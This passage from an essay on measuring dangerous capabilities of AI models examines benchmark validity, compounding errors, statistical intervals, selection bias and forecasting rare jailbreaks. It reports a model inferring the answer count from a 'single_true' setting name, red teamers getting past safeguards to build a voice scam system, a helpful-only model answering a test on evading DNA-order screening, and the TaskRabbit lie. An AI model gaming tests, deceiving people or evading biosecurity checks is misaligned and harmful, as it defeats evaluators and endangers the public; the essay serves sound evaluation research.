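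So the trial is good evidence that models with high scores on a written test didn't turn novices into competent virologists in mid-2025. It doesn't show that the models gave no help, and it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are much stronger and better at using tools. It also didn't test whether anyone could obtain materials or set up a laboratory. The novices had only four hours of training in using language models, and more practised users might have got more help from them.

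### The joining of many steps

Most test items are separate, but a real project is a sequence in which one bad step can ruin the rest. If a model is right on 90% of items and a project has eight independent steps, it gets through all of them without error only 43% of the time:

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

However, people check their work, so the same item score can accompany very different results. If the user catches half the model's mistakes and has it retry each of those steps once, the chance of success per step rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.945, and the chance of completing all eight steps rises to 64%.

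| Eight steps, with an average item score of 90% | Chance of completing all eight |
|---|---|
| Mistakes are independent and nobody checks | 43% |
| The user catches half the mistakes and retries once | 64% |
| The user catches every mistake and retries once | 92% |
| The model gets seven steps right 98% of the time and one step 34% of the time; nobody checks | 30% |
| All the mistakes fall in the same 10% of projects | 90% |

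These figures assume that the user makes no mistakes in carrying out correct advice. A novice who managed that only 80% of the time, and didn't check for mistakes, would complete the project in 7% of attempts. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the 90% alone whether the model is dangerous, and also needs to know who is using it and how easy its mistakes are to notice. A failed cell culture is often obvious within days, while a wrong choice of material may not show up until the end of the project.

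Compounding errors also make saturated tests more misleading. An improvement from 95% to 99% looks minor on a list of scores, but over eight unchecked steps it raises the chance of success from 66% to 92%.

The best remedy is to test whole tasks and record where the model fails. OpenAI does this in cybersecurity with 13 simulated networks, because its simpler challenges test isolated skills along scripted paths. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 completed 12 of the 13 scenarios and GPT-5.5 Instant, a less capable model, completed 10, according to OpenAI. But OpenAI counted a scenario as completed if any of 16 attempts succeeded. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would have a 56% chance of passing, so a pass shows what a model can sometimes do but is weak evidence of its reliability. GPT-5.5 Instant also failed a basic scenario but passed an expanded version of it.

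Whole tasks are slow to build, and there are usually too few of them to compare models precisely. SecureBio had Astra try to reproduce six biological AI models from published papers. OpenAI reports that a helpful-only version of Astra reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Reproducing a model is closer to real scientific work than answering a list of questions, but with only six tasks, one unusual paper can change the average a lot.

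### Why the answer mattered

An expert may see 20 correct answers without concern, then find the next one alarming because it removes an obstacle that has stopped people for years. A simple score counts all 21 equally. Reflection AI gives every question equal weight on the tests it scores by exact match. Suppose 95 of 100 questions are routine and five concern serious obstacles. A model that answers only the routine questions scores 95%. A second model that answers 60 routine questions and all five serious ones scores 65%, although it would probably worry an expert more.

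Full marks can also mean less than they seem to. On SecureBio's test of evading the safety checks on DNA orders, a helpful-only version of Astra produced the first answer to get full credit on both criteria. But SecureBio's experts had doubts about how efficient and reliable the approach was, and OpenAI says that its practical feasibility remains uncertain. The two criteria evidently didn't settle whether the plan would work.

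A score doesn't show how the model reached an answer either. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model had to pick out which proteins in a set of five would bind to a target. OpenAI deliberately didn't say how many were correct. When staff read the transcripts, they found that some unfinished versions of the model had worked out that only one was correct, because the name of a setting in the test software included "single_true". OpenAI is retiring the test, partly for this reason.

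Test writers can preserve some of the expert's judgement in the rubric. The rubrics for SecureBio's World-Class Biology test specify the scientific errors that matter as well as what a good answer must contain. Evaluators could also report results on the questions about serious obstacles separately. But someone still has to read the answers. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in Microsoft's experience, language models can recognise hate speech but are less reliable judges in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons-related fields, where the company has relied on specialists. Specialists could sensibly start with the highest-scoring answers, which are the most likely to influence a decision.

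### Details withheld because they are sensitive

The question that would best reveal what a model knows about a weapon may be too dangerous to write down, because its answer key would be a set of instructions. Test writers therefore use safer substitutes. The Virology Capabilities Test excludes explicitly hazardous material. In one of OpenAI's new tests for its highest biological threshold, the model has to predict which mutations will appear as bacteria and the viruses that infect them evolve. OpenAI says this task isn't directly relevant to threats but draws on understanding that might be. OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts to help set provisional thresholds for its three new tests, and Astra didn't reach any of them.

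If predicting these mutations is much harder than the dangerous task, a model could become dangerous long before it reached the threshold. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests checking whether scores on a substitute predict scores on similar but distinct tasks. Its example of a minimum standard is an R² above 0.25, meaning the substitute accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in the other scores. This standard is weak, and nobody can ethically test whether the substitute predicts performance on the dangerous task itself.

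Secrecy also makes ordinary discrepancies harder to resolve. In May 2026, OpenAI said SecureBio's virology test had 350 questions and gave 22.1% as the experts' median score. In September, it said the test had 322 questions and called the same 22.1% a mean. The test may have changed, or one description may be wrong. Knowing the number of questions or the type of average wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, so there is little reason not to clarify them.

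Developers can publish the number of tasks, the experts' qualifications, the grading method and the human baseline while keeping the questions secret. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses a reporting framework called STREAM to examine what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind included and omitted in three reports from spring 2025. A common framework makes omissions easier to spot. An outside specialist has to see the questions to check whether they are good, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.

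### How well benchmarks measure what they claim to

Benchmarks on harmless subjects have similar problems. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that 78% of the articles defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and about a third compared models with people. Only 53% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

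These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers assessed the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The review covered academic benchmarks up to 2024, few of which were about dangerous capabilities. Developers' own tests may be better, since developers have more money and access to specialists, or worse, since their tests don't have to pass a conference's peer review.

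Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of an ability separately and making sure that irrelevant skills don't affect the score. Even the format of an answer can affect it. In Reflection AI's biology tests, the instructions used a dollar sign to mark where the chosen letters should go. Some models copied the sign into their answers. An expert talking with the model would hardly have noticed, but the software treated those answers as missing until Reflection AI corrected for it.

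Evaluators can also look for problems by comparing scores on related tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a simple way to formalise the comparison, the latent factor model, in which

score = loading × ability + error

Nobody can observe the ability directly, and the loading is how strongly a test depends on it. If several biology tests depended on one ability, a model that did well on one should do well on the rest.

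Reflection AI's results don't quite fit that pattern. Kimi K3 beat Beam by 10 or 11 points on two tests of general biology but scored slightly lower than Beam in virology. Perhaps the virology test measures a more specialised skill. But Reflection AI didn't count refusals separately on that test, so Kimi K3 may have refused more questions.

### Microsoft's argument and the reply to it

Because turning experts' findings into a test loses so much, one alternative is to leave them as they are. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that red teaming differs from safety benchmarking because a benchmark measures kinds of harm that people already understand, while red teaming can discover new ones. Red teaming can also account for where a company uses a model. The same model poses much greater risks when summarising patients' records than when helping someone write a story.

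In one example, Microsoft's team tested whether a language model could run a scam by itself. They got past its safeguards, gave it information about persuasion techniques, and connected it to software that turned its text into speech and the victim's speech into text. The resulting system could talk someone into a scam. The worrying part was how easily these components could be combined, which a benchmark of persuasive writing would not have measured.

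But nobody can track or compare a finding that remains an anecdote. Suppose Microsoft's team builds the same system with next year's model and finds it more convincing. The cause may be a better model, better voice software, or better prompts from the team. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* criticizes many such exercises for taking place in private and producing short summaries that outsiders can't reproduce. Feffer and colleagues go further and say that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater".

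Microsoft's position is closer to this than the slogan suggests. Bullwinkel and colleagues call red teaming and benchmarking complementary and say that red teaming can inform new benchmarks. They also acknowledge that one harmful answer doesn't show how likely the model is to repeat it. Their argument supports keeping the original finding alongside any test built from it, but isn't a good reason to skip the test. For the scam system, evaluators could keep the voice software and prompts the same, change only the language model, and have volunteers rate the calls without knowing which model they heard.

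### What anecdotes distort

The expert's account is also incomplete, so it shouldn't be treated as the truth and the score as a poor copy of it. People remember and repeat vivid cases. The TaskRabbit lie became famous, for example, but the failed login at the end of the same run did not. Failures also go unrecorded because an expert who gets a dull answer usually tries something else. When Microsoft's team tested an image generator for gender bias, it avoided both problems by sending each prompt 50 times and labelling the people in every picture, even the unremarkable ones.

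The most serious distortion in an anecdote may be that it has no comparison group. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, four people completed the core tasks with the help of AI models, and five completed them without it. Interviews with only the first four would have made a convincing story about beginners who learned to produce a virus from a chatbot.

People also can't easily judge help they didn't have. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while those with models became less convinced that it had. An expert guessing how useful an answer would be to a novice could easily overestimate it, as the participants without models did.

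The helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.728 on the test as a whole, barely above the 0.726 that the equivalent version of GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored. An expert who saw only Astra's full-credit answer on DNA orders, which was a first for SecureBio, might reasonably have reported a breakthrough.

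## Statistical errors in tests built from one model's behaviour

An expert who sees a model succeed once learns that it can succeed, but very little about how often. After one success in one attempt, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. Even 30 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of about 10%, because a model with that rate would fail 30 times in a row in about 4% of cases. The chemistry lecturer who got the right diagnosis three times out of three can rule out only rates below about 29%. To rule out rates below 90%, she would need 36 successes in a row.

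These figures assume that the expert decided beforehand how many attempts to make and reported them all. They don't apply to a record that leaves out the number of attempts, such as the baker's note on sourdough.

The usual formula for error bars doesn't work with so few attempts. It gives the standard error of a success rate p over n attempts as

√(p(1 − p) / n)

which is zero when p is 0 or 1. One success in one attempt would therefore give a rate of 100%, plus or minus nothing. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, criticise this formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT) and so on large samples. In their simulations, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions, and did worse with fewer. They recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that treats every rate as equally likely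 at the start. For one success in one attempt, the Wilson interval runs from 21% to 100% and the Bayesian one from 16% to 99%. The 2.5% limit comes from an exact method that Bowyer and colleagues consider too cautious. The choice hardly matters here, since all three intervals are too wide to support a claim about frequency.

Repeating each question reduces the uncertainty in a test score, but only up to a point. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) separates the uncertainty due to randomness in the model's answers from the uncertainty due to which questions are in the test. In his example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Asking each question five times, as the UK's AI Security Institute typically does, would cut the variance of the score by 53% compared with asking once. Unlimited repetition would cut it by only 67%,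 and reducing it further would require more questions.

### Keeping the tasks that one model solved

Suppose two models, A and B, are equally good overall at diagnosing failed experiments but do well on different ones. On each task, each model has either an 80% or a 20% chance of success. The two chances are equally likely, and A's chance is independent of B's. Over a large set of tasks, both models score 50%.

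An expert now tries 100 of these tasks once each on model A and keeps the ones A solves. A solves about 40 of the 50 tasks that suit it and 10 of the 50 that don't. When evaluators rerun the 50 tasks she kept, A should solve 80% of the 40 and 20% of the 10, for a total of 34, or 68%. B should solve 25, or 50%.

| Tasks the expert keeps | A's score on a rerun | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 50% | 50% |
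| Those A solved in one attempt | 68% | 50% |
| Those A failed in one attempt | 32% | 50% |
| Those A solved three times out of three | 79% | 50% |

A's score falls from 100% to 68% on the rerun because some of its first successes were lucky. But A stays 18 points ahead of B however often evaluators repeat the test, because the tasks suit A. Confirming each finding more carefully increases this bias. If the expert keeps only tasks that A solves three times in a row, she removes most of the lucky successes, but the remaining tasks suit A even better.

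Experts usually record seeds because a model did something impressive. If B is the developer's next model, the test would show an 18-point drop between two equally able models, and could hide a real improvement of that size. Test writers make the opposite error when they look for tasks that the current model fails so that the test isn't too easy. The next model then scores 50% against the old model's 32% and seems to have improved, although it is equally able and only good at different tasks.

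The example exaggerates the problem, since real models share many strengths. If A and B had the same chance of success on 80% of tasks instead of half, B would score 61% on the tasks A had solved, and the gap would shrink to seven points.

### Evidence from tests filtered against models

Luck in the first trials can account for much of an apparent effect. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) reanalyses SkillsBench, which compares how AI agents perform with and without added "skills". In cases chosen because the agent succeeded in at least 80% of trials without the skill, adding it seemed to lower the success rate by 16.1 percentage points. In separate trials of the same cases, the drop was only 0.5 points, which is compatible with no effect. In cases chosen because the skill seemed to do harm, the average loss shrank from 56.2 points to 9.9 in separate trials, so some of the harm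 was real.

The same thing happens when test writers select failures. Contributors to *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very hard questions, could submit an exact-answer question only if several leading models had all got it wrong. Later runs still produced a few correct answers, partly because models don't always give the same answer twice.

Fresh trials remove the effect of luck, but not the bias towards or against a particular model. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that collecting a model's failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. The test leaves out skills the model already has, and another model can score higher by making different mistakes, not fewer. If a model probed for dangerous capabilities can already do nine of the ten steps in a threat model, a test built from its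 failures covers only the tenth, and evaluators won't notice if a later model is bad at the other nine.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the bias by filtering four test sets against each of 18 models in turn, removing the questions that were easy for that model. On one set, where models judge whether one sentence follows from another, most scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering against the strongest model. The ranking of the models changed with the model used as the filter. Almost every model fell several places on questions filtered against its own base model, and none rose.

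The filter also tended to keep questions on which human annotators disagreed. This matters for expert-level tests because a question that a strong model keeps getting wrong may have a bad answer key.

Phang and colleagues also looked at ANLI, for which crowdworkers wrote questions meant to fool a particular model. This is closer to expert probing than automatic filtering is. Most models did no better than chance on the last two rounds, but RoBERTa-large, the model the writers had been trying to fool, did markedly worse than chance. With only a few such datasets, Phang and colleagues drew no strong conclusion about human-written tests.

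These models were tiny by current standards, but the problem persists. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, studied 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examination for judges. He showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the four answer options for each question, in eight random orders, and removed every question it answered correctly at least five times. On the 8,128 questions that remained, Haiku scored 20.4% from the options alone, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6, which had played no part in the filtering, scored 51.5%.

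Ovcharov's filter was meant to remove shortcuts, not to select for an ability, so the result doesn't show how much selection distorts a capability score. It does show that removing every shortcut one model can exploit may do little to stop a stronger model from exploiting others. An expert who checks a new task for giveaway clues by trying it on last year's model could easily miss some.

Using several models seems to help a lot. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, chose its questions with a panel of models from five families, then checked how scores changed when the questions were chosen without each family's model. For OpenAI's and Google's models, the changes were smaller than the ordinary sampling error. The paper still advises caution in reading the scores of the panel models and their relatives. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) did a similar check, repeating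 its selection 45 times and leaving out a different pair of models each time. On average, a selected question was chosen again in about 90% of the runs. But this check compares panels of existing models, and a test for dangerous capabilities also has to work on a model much stronger than any of them.

None of these tests came from expert probing of dangerous capabilities, where the bias could be larger because a campaign often covers only one model.

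### A thousand variants of ten seeds

When a language model has turned a few seeds into hundreds of variants, a test can look far more precise than it is, because results on variants of the same seed tend to be correlated. The within-seed correlation ρ measures this. It is 0 if success on one variant is unrelated to success on another, and 1 if the model being tested always solves either all the variants of a seed or none.

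For n tasks in equal groups of m variants, a standard formula gives the number of independent tasks that would provide the same information:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose a test has 1,000 tasks, made up of 100 variants (m) of each of ten seeds. If the correlation between results on variants of the same seed (ρ) is 0.5, the effective number of tasks is 1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5), or about 20. A model that scores 50% on this test has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way. Treating all 1,000 tasks as independent would give a margin of about three points.

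| Seeds | Variants of each | Total tasks | Effective number (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 18 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 182 |

With ten seeds, going from 10 to 100 variants per seed therefore adds 900 tasks but only about as much information as two tasks from new seeds. An evaluator who can run 100 tasks learns five times as much from 100 seeds as from ten variants of each of ten seeds. Variants can't replace new seeds, but they are still useful for finding out whether a model's success depends on the wording.

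A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for some tests. Miller calculated clustered standard errors, which allow for related questions, for Anthropic models on three public benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 3.05 times the naive one. If the passages had equal numbers of questions, this would imply a correlation of about 0.54. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. On the reading test RACE-H, the ratio was only 1.10. The correlation varies between tests, so evaluators have to measure it for each one instead of assuming a value.

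The correction is easy to calculate. *evalci* (2026) describes a free software library that does it, and notes that researchers have largely reported evaluation scores without error bars. However, the correction is unreliable with very few seeds. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals were also too narrow for small tests, and they favour Bayesian methods that model the groups directly. With ten seeds, listing the ten separate success rates also helps, because readers can then see whether a score of 50% means that the model succeeds about half the time on every seed, or always on half the seeds and almost never on the rest.

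When two models take the same test, evaluators should compare their results seed by seed. Some seeds are hard for every model, and pairing the results cancels out this variation in difficulty. In one of Miller's examples, pairing reduces the variance of the difference between two models' scores by a third.

### Estimating what the experts missed

Even a precise score covers only the kinds of behaviour that somebody found. Comparing two experts' lists is one way to estimate how much is missing. Another, which needs only one list, is the Good–Turing rule, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing. It estimates the chance that the next finding will be of a new type as

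findings whose type has appeared only once / all findings

If a campaign produces 60 findings and nine of them are the only ones of their type, the estimated chance that the next finding will be of a new type is 9/60, or 15%. The estimate comes from treating each of the 60 findings in turn as the last to arrive. Only those nine would have been of a new type, because every other finding shares its type with at least one more.

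The 15% estimate is only a very rough guide because it is based on 60 findings. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a guaranteed margin of error that holds however common or rare the types are. At 95% confidence, that margin is about 67 percentage points for 60 findings, which is too wide to be useful. Reducing it to ten points would take about 2,600 findings. The actual error is probably much smaller than the guaranteed margin.

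The more serious problem is that the rule assumes random draws from a fixed source, and experts don't search at random. Suppose the expert repeats each of her nine one-off findings to check it, and records the repeats. She now has 69 findings and no type that appears only once, so the estimated chance of finding something new falls from 15% to zero, although she hasn't explored anything new. If she instead avoids subjects she has already covered, she collects many one-off findings and the estimate rises. The estimate also depends on how finely she divides the types, and it treats a trivial discovery the same as an alarming one.

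Software testers have the same problem. *STADS* (2018) applies the rule to programs that look for bugs by generating many inputs. It assumes that the chance of hitting each kind of bug stays roughly constant, so it examines how much bias arises when the program uses earlier results to choose new inputs. Human experts adapt far more than these programs do.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops a version for AI systems that allows some non-random search. If testers ask about a subject ten times as often as real users would, each new failure on that subject counts for a tenth as much. But this works only if testers know how their choice of tasks differs from real use, and the difference is limited. A virologist can't say how likely they were to think of a particular question. For misuse, evaluators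 would also have to know what attackers will ask.

Their method also lets testers check the result after every session and stop as soon as it is good enough. Doing this would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval. Li and colleagues tried the method on records of real coding sessions with AI agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 types. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish with 95% confidence that the next session had less than a 10% chance of revealing a new type of failure. An expert working by hand manages only a few conversations in one sitting, so expert probing alone can't provide this kind of assurance.

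### Forecasting rare behaviour

Testers may also miss a behaviour because it is rare. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict from a few hundred prompts what will happen with tens of thousands. They estimate the probability that each prompt produces the behaviour, which may be tiny but is rarely zero, rather than only recording whether it did. They then study how the highest probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases.

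They first convert each probability to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The logarithm of the share of prompts that score above a threshold ψ should fall roughly in a straight line as ψ rises through the highest scores. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to predict the highest score in a much larger set of prompts.

For example, suppose that one prompt in ten works at least 0.01% of the time, and one in 100 works at least 0.1% of the time. Between these points, −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If the line continues, it falls by another quarter with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. One prompt in 1,000 should then work about 0.6% of the time, one in 10,000 about 2%, and one in 100,000 about 5%. A tester who tried 100 prompts once each would almost certainly have seen none of them work.

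Jones and colleagues tested the method on a large set of requests for dangerous information, written by a language model. When they used 900 prompts to forecast how well the most effective of 90,000 would work, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method did so 72% of the time. A tenfold error is large, but such a forecast is still more useful than a report that 900 prompts produced nothing.

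Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific text, which takes little compute but misses other useful answers. A smaller experiment took repeated samples and counted any answer containing a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the best prompt would work more than half the time.

The method relies on the ten highest scores, so one unusual prompt can change the forecast considerably. Jones and colleagues extended their forecasts by at most a factor of 1,000, while a popular model answers billions of prompts. They also drew the small and large sets from the same source, so the method doesn't account for attackers who adapt to the model's answers. An evaluator could generate thousands of prompts from one expert's seed and forecast how often the best of them would work, but she would learn nothing about a subject the expert never raised. Because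 the tested models had learned to refuse such requests, the forecasts mostly measure how reliably a model refuses rather than how much it knows.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) studies the same problem using 309 queries and 25 paraphrases of each. Estimates from 30% of these prompts closely predicted the risk on the other 70%. But if the researchers divided the prompts at random, nearly every query had paraphrases in both parts, and predicting the risk of a new paraphrase is much easier than predicting the risk of a new subject.

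### Remedies and their costs

Evaluators can keep the tasks for developing a test separate from those for the final score, as the UK's AI Security Institute does for elicitation. The expert's original seeds belong in the development set, because someone chose them based on how a model behaved. All variants of a seed should also stay in the same set. Otherwise, the final test will contain near-copies of tasks the evaluators have already used to adjust their prompts and rubrics. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) reports a division of this kind, with tasks grouped into "worlds". The ten hardest worlds make up the test, and the developers released ten tasks from the eleventh for others to practise on.

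Dividing the seeds this way makes the score less precise. If the evaluator with ten seeds reserves five for development, the effective number of tasks in the final test drops from 20 to 10, and the margin of error grows from 22 points to 31. A small campaign may not produce enough seeds to divide usefully, and the evaluators then have to find more before they can report a score.

Collecting seeds from several models reduces the bias towards any one of them. If half the tasks in the earlier example came from A's successes and half from B's, both would score 59%, and comparing them would be fair. But an equally able new model, C, would still score 50% and look nine points worse. With six models supplying seeds, the gap would be three points. The main drawback is that experts would have less time for each model. An expert with 10 hours for a whole area of misuse would have less than two hours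 for each of six models, and would probably find only what was easy to find in all of them.

Fresh tasks avoid the problem completely if a specialist writes them from the definition of the ability, without trying them on any model, and the evaluators keep every sound one. A and B would then both score 50%. However, many of the tasks may be too easy or too hard to be informative. *APEX-Accounting* began with 599 candidate tasks, found that leading models did well on most of them, and used three models to select the hardest. This left more room to tell models apart, but it probably also put those three models at a disadvantage against later ones.

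An easy test needs many more questions to detect an improvement. Bowman and Dahl point out that detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about 100 times as many questions as detecting one from 80% to 81%. Choosing tasks by how well people do on them would be a good compromise, because it controls the difficulty without favouring any model. Evaluators who need a human baseline have to collect those results anyway.

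Logging every attempt, including the uninteresting ones, is the easiest remedy and should come first. Without a log, nobody can calculate an interval for a finding or tell how many tasks the expert discarded. The log also shows how often probing finds anything. If the 60 findings came from 600 conversations, the chance that the next conversation reveals something new is about 9 in 600, or 1.5%, not 15%. Software can store the conversations automatically, although transcripts about weapons need secure storage.

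Someone still has to label each session, which is expensive if specialists have to read thousands of them. Li and colleagues tested having a language model label every session and a more reliable reviewer check some of them. To reach the same 10% limit on new failures, this method needed 896 checked labels instead of 3,045, but almost three times as many sessions (8,943). It is worthwhile when running the model is cheap and the reviewers have little time, as is usually the case with virologists.
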